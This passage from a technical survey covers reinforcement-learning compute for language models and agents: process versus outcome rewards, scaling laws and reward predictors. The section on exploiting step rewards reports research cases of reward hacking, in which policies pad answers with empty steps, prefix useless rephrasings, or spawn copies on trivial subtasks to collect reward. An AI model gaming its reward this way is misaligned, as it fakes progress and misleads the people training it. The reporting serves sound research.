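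The highest reported share comes from a weaker source, an article by the marketing firm Digital Applied. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor disclosed using more compute for reinforcement learning on its Composer 1.5 model than for pretraining the base model, which would put reinforcement learning at over half of the two combined. The article also reports a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning on the same pretrained base. A twentyfold increase for R1-Zero would have taken about 2 million GPU-hours, or three-quarters of the GPU-hours used for its pretraining.

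## Step-by-step rewards for language models

DeepSeek-R1-Zero received its main reward only at the end of an answer that could run to tens of thousands of tokens. An outcome reward like this takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but it doesn't show which parts of the answer helped. A process reward scores each step of reasoning, or each turn of an agent, where a turn is one output (such as a tool call) and the environment's response. This form of reward shaping can reduce the number of answers a model needs to learn from, but it usually requires a second model for scoring, which reduces the compute savings and sometimes eliminates them.

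### One reward for a long episode

In the usual set-up for agents, as *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines it, the last token of the episode receives the whole reward and every earlier token receives zero. GRPO then gives every token in the episode the same advantage. If an agent makes 29 sensible tool calls and one that deletes a file it needs, and the task fails as a result, the update makes all 30 calls less likely.

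This averages out over many episodes, because sensible calls also appear in successful episodes and the deletion rarely does. But the longer the episodes are, the more of them it takes to distinguish one bad call from the rest. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) adds that outcome rewards can encourage faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

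### Where step rewards come from

The most direct way to get step-by-step rewards is to have people label the steps, as Hunter Lightman and colleagues did for mathematical solutions in 2023, but this is too expensive to repeat whenever the policy changes. For code, software can sometimes do the labelling. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes PRLCoder, which judges code line by line by compiling and testing it.

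Another method estimates the chance of success after a given step by having a model finish the answer many times from that point and counting how often it succeeds. With 20 continuations and a true success rate of 50%, the estimate is typically off by about 11 percentage points. The method also takes a lot of compute. VinePPO, which estimates values this way throughout training, took 13.9 hours to run 96 training steps on eight GPUs in a test by Cui and colleagues. Their own method, PRIME, took 1.2 hours for the same number of steps on the same GPUs, with similar accuracy (18.8%, compared with 18.4% for VinePPO).

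PRIME gets step rewards from outcome labels alone, using an idea from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). The scorer is a second language model, π_φ, which starts as a copy of the policy. A frozen copy, π_ref, serves as a reference. Each token *y*ₜ earns

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{ref}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Training adjusts the scorer so that the sum of these rewards over an answer predicts whether the answer is right. If the scorer gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the token's reward is 0.035 at PRIME's setting of β = 0.05. The scorer learns from the same graded answers as the policy, so it needs no extra labels or continuations.

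Cui and colleagues describe this as potential-based shaping, but the 1999 guarantee requires every episode to end with a potential of zero. PRIME's rewards add up to the scorer's rating of the whole answer, so errors in that rating could still change which policy looks best.

### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step should earn a reward for improving the chance of success. They measure this chance with a separate model, the prover, which tries to finish the answer from that point. If the prover succeeds with probability *V*ₕ after step *h*, the step's progress is

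$$A_h = V_h - V_{h-1}$$

This is the potential-based form, with the prover's chance of success as the potential and no discounting. Suppose the prover solves a problem 30% of the time from the question alone, and the policy then writes three steps.

| Step | Prover's chance before | Prover's chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Restates the equation | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
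| Makes a slip and gives a wrong answer | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |

An outcome reward would score all three steps as equally bad. Rewarding each step by the prover's chance of success after it would give the useless second step 0.60. Rewarding progress would give the first step a positive reward, the second zero, and the third a negative reward.

The three progress rewards add up to −0.30, which is the outcome (0) minus the starting chance (0.30). If the update credited each step with its own progress plus all later progress, that step's total would always be the outcome minus the chance before the step. This could reduce noise, but on average it would favour the same steps as the outcome reward. Setlur and colleagues therefore add only a step's own progress to its outcome-based value. A good step can then receive credit even if the answer fails, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the best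 policy stays the same.

The prover also has to differ from the policy, since using the policy would only duplicate the outcome signal. A prover that is too weak fails after every step, and one that is too strong recovers from any mistake. If a step raises the policy's own chance of success from 5% to 10%, a prover that gets four attempts would go from 19% to 34%, which makes the step's effect clearer. A prover that gets 100 attempts would go from 99.4% to almost 100%, which is barely a difference. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, a model with 2 billion parameters was the better prover even for a policy with 9 billion.

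### Fewer samples and total compute

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics. Models trained with progress rewards scored over 7 percentage points higher than those trained with outcome rewards alone, and they matched the outcome-only accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples. The smaller model also solved more problems with progress rewards than with outcome rewards when it had up to 128 attempts at each. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-only model did worse than it had before reinforcement learning, much as Yue and colleagues found.

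These figures leave out the compute used to build the scorer. The researchers collected over 300,000 partial answers and had the prover continue each about 20 times, for at least 6 million continuations. The whole outcome-only run for the smaller model used 320,000 answers (10,000 batches of 32). A continuation takes less compute than a training answer because it is shorter and isn't used to update any network. If continuations average half the length of an answer, each takes about one-fourteenth the compute of a training answer, counting updates to the policy and value networks. Together they would then take as much compute as about 430,000 training answers, more than the entire outcome-only run.

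That estimate excludes training the 9-billion-parameter scorer and running it on every answer, so the method probably increases total compute unless many runs share one scorer. Setlur and colleagues report that progress rewards make search 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient, but this applies to choosing among the answers of an already trained model.

Cui and colleagues account more completely for PRIME's compute use. They compared PRIME with outcome rewards on a 7-billion-parameter model, using the same GPUs, questions and number of answers. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps, but each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, mostly because of updates to the scorer. It therefore reduced GPU time by a factor of about 1.95, rather than the 2.5 suggested by the step count.

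After 240 steps, the model trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven tests, compared with 36.9% for the model trained only on outcome rewards. The PRIME model had already reached 36.8% by step 80, but it stayed at about that level until at least step 160, so the measured speed-up depends on the point of comparison. The gain also depended on the algorithm, and adding PRIME to GRPO raised the average by only 1.7 points.

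| Comparison | Reduction in samples or steps | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Progress rewards and outcome rewards (Setlur and colleagues) | 5 to 6 times | Probably none for a single run |
| PRIME and outcome rewards (Cui and colleagues) | 2.5 times | About 1.95 times |
| PRIME and the first stage of DeepScaleR (Cui and colleagues) | 3.2 times | About 1.3 times |

DeepScaleR, a project by another team, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards. PRIME matched its training accuracy in 330 steps instead of 1,040. The compute saving was proportionally smaller, from an estimated 600 GPU-hours to 447, because each PRIME step used more than twice as many GPU-hours. Cui and colleagues estimate that PRIME adds only about 18% to the training time in this setting, so hardware and software probably account for much of the difference in GPU-hours per step. PRIME also scored slightly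 lower on the AIME, at 32.1% compared with DeepScaleR's 33.9%.

A smaller scorer might reduce the overhead. In another test by Cui and colleagues, average accuracy was nearly the same with scorers of 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters (32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%).

### Why DeepSeek used outcome rewards

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 and set them aside. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is right. Models gave unsatisfactory labels, and human labelling did not scale. Third, the policy can exploit a learned scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more compute.

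DeepSeek found step-by-step reward models useful for ranking finished answers, but judged that their benefit in large-scale training was small compared with the extra computation. It presents this as its own experience and does not rule out the approach. PRIME partly answers the objection because it needs no step labels and updates its scorer during training. Cui and colleagues found that a scorer updated this way improved, while a fixed scorer became steadily less accurate as the policy changed, despite learning from 500,000 extra examples.

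### Exploiting step rewards

When Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step for the prover's chance of success instead of for progress, the policy learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM". The step made no progress, but it earned a reward because a strong prover could still solve the problem afterwards. In several training runs, the policy kept doing this and did not find the better solution. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models produced nonsense text or unnecessary steps to collect step rewards, and that clipping the rewards and bounding their total reduced the problem.

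Adding up step rewards lets a model raise its total by padding its answer with empty steps. Suppose a scorer gives three steps 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Inserting five empty steps that each score 0.9 raises the total from 1.9 to 6.4 without fixing the bad step. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE that uses the lowest score instead of the sum, so the padded answer still gets 0.1.

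Agents can exploit subgoals in the same way. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent could delegate parts of a crafting task to copies of itself. When it earned a bonus for each copy that succeeded, it launched many copies on easy, unnecessary tasks. Training steps grew longer, and the success rate fell sharply after step 40. But rewarding each copy for its own task and the main agent for the whole task worked better than giving every copy the main agent's reward.

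### Rewards for an agent's turns

An agent's turn is harder to judge than a line of mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an agent may fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no single wrong step. Most comparisons from 2026 still favour rewarding individual turns.

*TRACE* (2026) rewards each turn of a web research agent by how much it raises the probability that a reference model gives to the correct answer. With the same 4-billion-parameter model and training set-up, adding these turn rewards to outcome rewards raised the score on BrowseComp-Plus from 30.0 to 32.4. Dividing each change by the remaining room for improvement raised it to 34.6. Weighting the turn rewards too heavily made the agent worse, because they began to outweigh the final result.

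Step-by-step rewards appear to help more on longer tasks. *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) rewards a group of search agents whenever a turn improves their draft answer. Without these rewards, scores fell by an average of 3.9% on questions that needed one search step and 15.2% on questions that needed several.

Step-level rewards can look better than they are when the outcome-only baseline is unstable. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to repair software. With outcome rewards, the model improved for 15 training steps, then fell back to about its starting level by step 20, while with step-level rewards it improved steadily over all 30 steps.

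But in *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on a similar collection of repair tasks and raised its success rate on the same benchmark from 31.3% to 47.9%. Their reward depended only on the final state of each attempt, with a small penalty for producing no patch that could be tested. They updated the policy once per batch, so it never learned from outdated attempts, and penalised it for drifting far from the original model. The two projects used different software to run the agent, so comparing them does not isolate the cause of the difference, but the result shows that training with outcome rewards does not always collapse on this task.

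Pu and colleagues also tested a denser reward. Their main experiment used AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email, over as many as 50 turns. The reward was 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise. Replacing it with the fraction of tests passed lowered the success rate from 79.5% to 77.7%. Each version was run only once, so a gap this small may be due to chance. Like the original reward, the fractional one arrives at the end of the episode, so the experiment tested partial credit and doesn't show whether rewarding each turn would help.

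These comparisons generally match the number of training steps rather than total compute. In *How Much, Then Where* (2026), jobs that generated extra continuations to assign credit took about six hours on eight A100s, while comparison jobs without continuations took about five. The 20% overhead is modest, but a fair test would let the outcome-only agent train for the extra hour. The difference could be much larger when turn rewards come from a large judge model, as in *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), which averages several judgements of every turn.

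### When a pretrained model needs step rewards

GRPO learns from outcomes only when a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of *n* meets this condition with probability

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

Pu and colleagues use this formula to choose the group size. For a task with a 5% success rate, a group of 8 is informative 34% of the time, compared with 81% for a group of 32. In their AppWorld run, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about 10 of the 90 training steps, so partial credit could add little after that. Reducing the group size from 32 to 8 lowered the success rate by 16.4 points, although that run also had only a quarter as many attempts.

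Outcome rewards were therefore enough, but they required more experience. The full run used about 260,000 attempts (90 tasks, 32 attempts each, 90 steps). Pu and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so they did not test partial credit with groups of 8, where it would have had the best chance of saving attempts.

For harder tasks, larger groups soon become impractical. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group needs about 1,600 attempts to be informative 80% of the time. An intermediate reward can help here, but only if the attempts earn different amounts of it. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, express this as a condition on the variance of rewards within a group. If *O* is the outcome and Φ is the intermediate reward, with weight β, then

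$$\mathrm{Var}(O + \beta\Phi) = \mathrm{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(O,\Phi)$$

When every attempt fails, only the middle term can be above zero. If some attempts complete two subgoals and others complete four, the model can learn from the difference. But if no attempt completes a subgoal, Φ is the same for all of them, and neither the extra reward nor the outcome gives the model anything to learn from.

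Step rewards should therefore save the most experience when a pretrained model rarely finishes a task but often gets part of the way, and a program can check that partial progress. They can also help a model that often succeeds, by showing which steps mattered. Cui and colleagues trained with PRIME only on questions of medium difficulty, where outcomes already varied. Its advantage of about four points persisted when they raised the number of answers per question from 4 to 16.

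Checking for bad actions is often easier than checking for progress. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, Li and Shi penalised harmful commands, such as deleting files or databases, and the average number of harmful commands per episode fell from 3.7 to 0.7. Success rates were 12% without the penalty and 10% with it, too low and variable to show a difference. In a separate test with no outcome reward, penalties alone reduced success to zero in every run, because the safest policy was to do nothing.

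## How the cost grows with episode length

An episode ten times as long takes roughly ten times as much compute to generate. Total compute also depends on whether the agent needs more episodes to learn. For the silent lock, each extra dial doubles the number of episodes, but that number grows much more slowly in tasks that don't require this kind of search.

### Measuring performance in compute

Game scores are a poor yardstick for this question because they rise unevenly. In StarPilot, an agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance, the least compute with which any network in a family can reach the same score. They found that intrinsic performance, *I*, depends in a regular way on the network's parameters, *N*, and the environment steps it trains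 for, *E*:

$$\frac{1}{I^{\,s}} = \left(\frac{n_0}{N}\right)^{p} + \left(\frac{e_0}{E}\right)^{q}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as it gathers experience. The other symbols are constants fitted to each task. For a compute budget *C*, the best network size is then

$$N^* = a\,C^{\,b}$$

The exponent *b* was between 0.40 and 0.65 in three games including StarPilot, and about 0.76 in one-on-one Dota 2. If a longer horizon changes only the coefficient *a*, it multiplies the compute needed for every network size by the same factor. If it lowers *b*, that factor increases with network size.

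### Labelling digits with a longer horizon

To separate the two cases, Hilton and colleagues needed a task in which they could change the horizon and nothing else. Their agent sees a random handwritten digit at each step and earns a reward of 1 for naming it correctly. Each answer affects only its own reward, but the researchers made the algorithm credit every reward to all earlier answers as well, with a discount factor of

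$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{2}{h+1}$$

where *h* is the horizon, from 1 to 256 steps. Later rewards have nothing to do with the current answer, so they only add noise to its estimated value. The variance of that noise is

$$(\gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots)\,\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(h + \tfrac{1}{h} - 2\right)\mathrm{Var}(r)$$

This variance is zero at a horizon of 1 and 63.5 times the variance of a single reward at 256. An agent can cancel the extra noise by averaging over a proportionally larger batch, so the number of steps it needs should be a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon *h*. The steps needed for 99% accuracy fit this pattern closely, but less well for short horizons and large networks.

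Hilton and colleagues conclude that the horizon mostly changes the coefficient, not the exponent. The fitted exponent fell from 0.80 at the shortest horizon to 0.66 at the longest, but they attribute this to not training the larger networks for long enough. Their conclusion therefore rests partly on the theory.

The result bears on Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, in which she estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by basing the size of the network on the human brain and the amount of training on scaling laws. Hilton and colleagues describe her "effective horizon length" as proportional to the training data required, and as covering sparse and noisy rewards as well as delay. If two tasks need the same network and one has an effective horizon 1,000 times as long, that task takes 1,000 times as much training compute.

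The results on the digit task support proportional growth only when the horizon is long enough to make the fixed amount negligible. According to the fitted equations, a horizon 256 times as long raised the compute budget for a 500,000-parameter network only about fourfold. The number of steps between action and reward can therefore be much larger than the effective horizon. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed amount is ever negligible in realistic tasks.

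The digit task also involves no exploration, and needing to explore can make the required compute grow much faster. For the same network size, efficient training took about 2,000 times as long on Dota 2 as on digits with a horizon of 1. Delay might explain part of the gap, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

### One bit per episode

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that models get less information per token from reinforcement learning as episodes get longer. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, so a model receives at most 0.0001 bits per token from a 10,000-token episode. In pretraining, it learns from every token it predicts. Ord estimates that each of these tokens provides at most 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. Three bits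 is 30,000 times the maximum per token in a 10,000-token episode and 3 million times the maximum in a million-token episode.

An episode's success-or-failure result provides at most one bit of information on average, and only when the success rate is 50%. The average falls to 0.29 bits at a 5% success rate and 0.08 bits at 1%.

By itself, this argument implies that compute grows in proportion to episode length. If a skill takes a fixed number of bits to learn, it takes a fixed number of episodes, and only their length changes. Compute grows at the same rate in the digit task at long horizons.

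The comparison with pretraining is harder to interpret because some bits improve a model more than others. The accuracy rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers carried at most 0.7 megabytes of information. At 3 bits per token, its base model's pretraining data carried about 5.5 terabytes. Pretraining supplied roughly 300,000 times as much information per GPU-hour, yet training on the rewards raised the model's accuracy on the AIME fivefold, possibly because the base model already had most of the skills it needed. Choosing one of a million existing strategies takes only 20 bits, while describing a new one could take far more.

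Ord similarly argues that much of what a model learns in pretraining is useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, while knowing whether it succeeded at a task is nearly always valuable. He adds that partial credit could raise the one-bit limit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. His best guess is that reinforcement learning will produce deep skill in the areas it covers, but much less of the unexpected breadth that pretraining produced.

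### Ten thousand times more training

*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, October 2025) makes a second argument, based on OpenAI's published charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME. Using 100 times as much compute to answer (inference scaling) raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that, at that rate, matching the gain from inference scaling would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning.

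A later chart shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% as training increases 10,000-fold across o1 and then o3. Extending the two training curves in straight lines gives training increases of 4,000-fold and 7,000-fold for a rise from 20% to 80%, so 10,000 is a rounded figure. Ord also notes that o3, after ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, used about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weak support because Ord infers GPT-5's training compute from the pattern he is testing.

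Ord compares this with pretraining by using earlier estimates that 100 times as much training gives about the same gain as 1,000 times as much inference. By this comparison, a gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

The information argument does not explain why reinforcement learning's curve is so much shallower than pretraining's. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, its curve would be further to the right on a logarithmic axis but just as steep. A shallower curve means that reinforcement learning becomes less efficient relative to pretraining as training continues.

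When answers lengthen during training, as R1-Zero's did, compute grows faster than the number of answers. If length grows in proportion to the number of answers written so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute produces only ten times as many answers. A gain that takes a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute would then take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. This explains only two of the four extra factors of ten in Ord's estimate.

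Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data are too limited for strong conclusions. Ord read slopes from a few points on charts, some with no numbers on the compute axis, and these slopes can depend on details that outsiders don't know. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI pointed to a newer training method that improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, though at a much smaller scale.

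Epoch AI agrees with Ord that harder tasks often need longer outputs, and that users pay for these outputs each time they run a task. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If the trend holds, it would offset a 100-fold increase in inference cost in two to three years. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well on them.

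### The forecast and the models of 2026

Ord expected that reinforcement learning would soon stop delivering gains from small increases in total compute. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025.

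In the October post, Ord predicted one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5 from 10 times as much reinforcement learning. In a revised version, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), he allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times as much.

Models kept improving in 2026, and in October a team of Gemini 4 Argon agents finished Minecraft. This doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the forecast allowed for further jumps and was about how much compute one source of progress would need. Better pretraining, better algorithms and longer answers could all have contributed.

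Reported budgets differ in how much training compute goes to reinforcement learning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports a 17% share, which could still grow without adding much to the total, while Cursor reportedly used more compute on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. A company with a small base model can do this on a modest budget, so Cursor's example is weak evidence about the largest models. A direct test would compare the same 2026 model after different amounts of reinforcement learning, with answer length held fixed.

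### ScaleRL

The steeper curve that Epoch AI mentions comes from ScaleRL, a training recipe by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test which choices still help as compute grows. They describe each run with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

*R*_C is the share of correct answers after compute *C*, and *R*₀ is the share at the start. *A* is the ceiling *R*_C approaches, *C*_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply *R*_C climbs.

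In one set of 16,000-hour runs, *B* was about 2 for ScaleRL, which means that a run needs four times as much compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain. Ord's 10,000-fold increase would correspond to a *B* of about 0.3 if the ceiling were 100%. The two values aren't directly comparable, because each sigmoid describes one model on a fixed set of questions, while OpenAI's curve covers two models and far more compute. But the sigmoid suggests a different problem from Ord's. A run can improve quickly and then stop, after which more compute doesn't help unless something raises the ceiling.

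The largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero used, though on newer GPUs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the rest. Three smaller runs with identical settings gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

Some changes raised the performance ceiling, such as using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe. Other changes, such as reducing the time GPUs spent waiting for one another, mainly let the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that did better in short runs had lower ceilings, so relying on short runs could lead to choosing the wrong method.

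When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on episode length from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model learned more slowly at first but ended with a higher score. So, at least for mathematics problems, long episodes are worth using only when the compute budget is large.

Using a larger model also helped. A model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement-learning compute, not counting the difference in pretraining. Khatri and colleagues tested mathematics and some programming, and left multi-turn agents to future work.

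### Craftax with a thousand times more compute

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues returned to small networks trained from scratch. Intrinsic performance is defined by the compute already used, so it cannot predict the score from a larger compute budget. They therefore rated agents on an Elo scale, treating two agents as opponents and comparing their scores on the same game levels.

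In both StarPilot and Craftax, the best agent's rating rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute. In Craftax this was 224 points, enough for the stronger agent to win about 78% of comparisons. The researchers fitted this trend to runs of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the ratings in each game were about 80 points below the trend, so returns may diminish slightly faster than it implies.

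The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published agent. It trained for 135 billion steps, compared with 4 billion for the earlier agent and a million for Dedieu and colleagues' world-model agent. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second could perform the 10¹⁹ operations in 28 hours, not counting the simulator. This is further evidence that model-free learning can be a good use of compute when the simulator is fast. But Zheng and colleagues tested only one model-free algorithm, so they do not show how a world model would scale.

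Zheng and colleagues also found a range of compute in which the larger of two networks did worse. It was ahead at 10¹⁴ operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴, and ahead again at 10¹⁵. In between, both agents had learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more reward, and had stopped fighting enemies on the way. The researchers suggest that replacing one skill with another needs no extra capacity, so the smaller network benefited from taking more steps with the same compute. They doubt that every environment has a simple scaling law. Their experiments did not vary the horizon.

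### Environments, tasks and attempts

*How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to give language-model agents more experience: more environments, more tasks, and more attempts at each task in each environment. It varied one at a time and measured how quickly the loss, defined as the negative logarithm of the success rate, fell towards its floor. The table gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems by running code.

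| What increases | Exponent | Fall in the remaining loss from doubling it | Increase needed to halve the remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% | 5 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 16% | 14 times |
| Attempts | 0.11 | 7% | about 550 times |

The order was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and type of task. This matters because each attempt takes more compute as episodes get longer. In the tests of environments and tasks, the total number of attempts stayed constant, so the gains came from using them on more varied material.

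Whether new environments help more than new tasks depends on what counts as a new environment. Where He and colleagues could separate two kinds, new "worlds", such as unfamiliar code repositories or apps, had an exponent of 0.44. New sets of tools or rules within the same world had an exponent of 0.28, about the same as new tasks, but each cost 23 times as much to generate as a task, so tasks were better value. New worlds were the best value up to about $40 each, and a repository with working tests may well cost more than that. More attempts at the same tasks ranked last in every case.

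He and colleagues used these results to divide a fixed compute budget. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 51.3% success with their division, 47.3% with one adapted from pretraining, and 42.9% when nearly all the budget went on attempts. Their division could match the other two with 1.4 and 1.7 times less compute, respectively. The budget was only about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, and at the smallest budgets the three divisions were within about a percentage point of each other. Accounting for the measured overhead of long episodes, delays and failures shifted the best division slightly towards tasks and attempts.

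In the same experiments, step rewards (at least three checkable rewards per attempt instead of one at the end) reduced the loss as much as running 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts. They did not change the exponents for environments and tasks. The exponent for attempts is so low that this reduces the part of the loss that depends on the number of attempts by only 4% to 8%. The experiments did not include tasks at which the agent almost never succeeds.

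### When to stop an episode

Agents that act over many turns need a turn limit, and a high limit can waste compute. *Elastic Horizon* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained separate models with limits of 10 to 80 turns. On AppWorld, the validation score rose from about 17% with 10 turns to 60% with 30, then stayed about the same up to 60 turns. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, the score levelled off at about 20 turns.

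The method adjusts the turn limit during training. It takes the length that 90% of the last 100 successful attempts did not exceed and adds 10 turns to leave room for harder tasks. The limit then moves a tenth of the way to this target. For example, if the limit is 50 and 90% of the successes took at most 22 turns, the target is 32 and the next limit is 48.2. Earlier methods only raise the limit on a fixed schedule. The table shows average success rates for models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters.

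| Turn limit | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| Rising in stages from 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| Rising steadily from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

With the larger model on AppWorld, Elastic Horizon used up to 25% fewer tokens per training step than the fixed limit of 50 turns. With the smaller model, it used 28% fewer tokens in total to reach a 50% success rate. The table omits an obvious comparison, a fixed limit of about 30 turns, which the earlier tests suggest would have achieved much of the same reduction on AppWorld. But finding that limit took several full training runs, while Elastic Horizon finds a suitable one during a single run.

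Token counts also leave out time spent waiting for the environment, so the saving in accelerator-hours could differ. The method keeps its starting limit until it has enough successful attempts to measure. If a task takes 200 turns and the limit starts at 15, the agent will never succeed, and the limit will never rise.

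## World models for training language agents

Two experiments from 2026 used world models to train language-model agents. WMRL used one to predict the results of machine-learning programs instead of running them. Each program can occupy a GPU for many minutes, and predicting the results cut the GPU-hours for training to about a third. WM-PPO used a world model to predict the next observation in text games, which answer a command almost instantly and with very little compute. This raised success with a similar number of real steps, but used more GPU-hours.

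### Predicting a program's score

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Kaggle competitions, in which entrants build machine-learning models and are ranked on a leaderboard. The agent reads a description of the task, writes a program, and has up to four turns to improve it. Its reward is its percentile on the real competition's leaderboard, scaled from 0 to 1.

Each program runs in its own sandbox with its own GPU for up to 20 minutes. The agent learns with GRPO, which collects 64 attempts per training step (eight groups of eight), so scoring one batch of final programs can take up to 21 GPU-hours. Writing the programs takes much less GPU time because one GPU can generate text for many attempts at once.

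WMRL, short for World Model RL, uses a language model to predict the result. The predictor reads the task and the program, then writes a report in the same format as the real environment's, including a score. It is a frozen copy of the agent's base model, Qwen3.5 with 4 billion or 9 billion parameters, so the agent can't be learning from a stronger model. A prediction involves at most about 13,000 tokens. For the smaller model, this takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, or about a second on an A100 running at a third of its peak speed.

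This is a world model only in a loose sense. It predicts the outcome of a whole program but not the intermediate states, such as the accuracy after each pass over the data, so it resembles the learned scorers behind step rewards more than DreamerV3's model. Its errors have little chance to build up the way they can over a long imagined rollout in Dreamer 4, but the agent can still learn to write programs that the predictor scores too highly.

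### Bias and noise

Yang and colleagues split the predicted score of an attempt into three parts:

$$\hat r = r + b + \xi$$

Here *r* is the true score. The bias *b* is the error that would remain after averaging many predictions for the same attempt, and ξ is random noise with mean zero.

GRPO cancels some of the predictor's bias because it compares each score with the group's average. If the predictor overrates all eight programs by 0.1, the update stays the same. But if it overrates neural networks by 0.2 and scores decision trees correctly, a neural network with a true score of 0.4 gets 0.6 and beats a decision tree with a true score of 0.5, so the agent learns to write the worse program.

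For an agent that trains only on predictions, they derive a bound on how far its expected score *J*_T is from the best possible score *J*\* after *T* updates:

$$J^* - J_T \;\le\; \left(1-\frac{\eta\mu}{4}\right)^{T}\Delta_0 + \frac{32M^2}{\mu}B^2 + \frac{4L\eta}{\mu}V$$

Δ₀ is the gap at the start, η is the size of each update, *B* is the largest bias, and *V* is the variance of the update, which grows with the noise. *L*, μ and *M* are constants that describe the objective and the policy. More training shrinks the first term, and smaller updates shrink the last. Neither changes the middle term, so a biased predictor can limit the agent's performance however long it trains. The proof assumes that training never gets stuck at a suboptimal policy, which is doubtful for a language model. The bound is therefore more useful for distinguishing the effects of bias and noise than for estimating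 their size.

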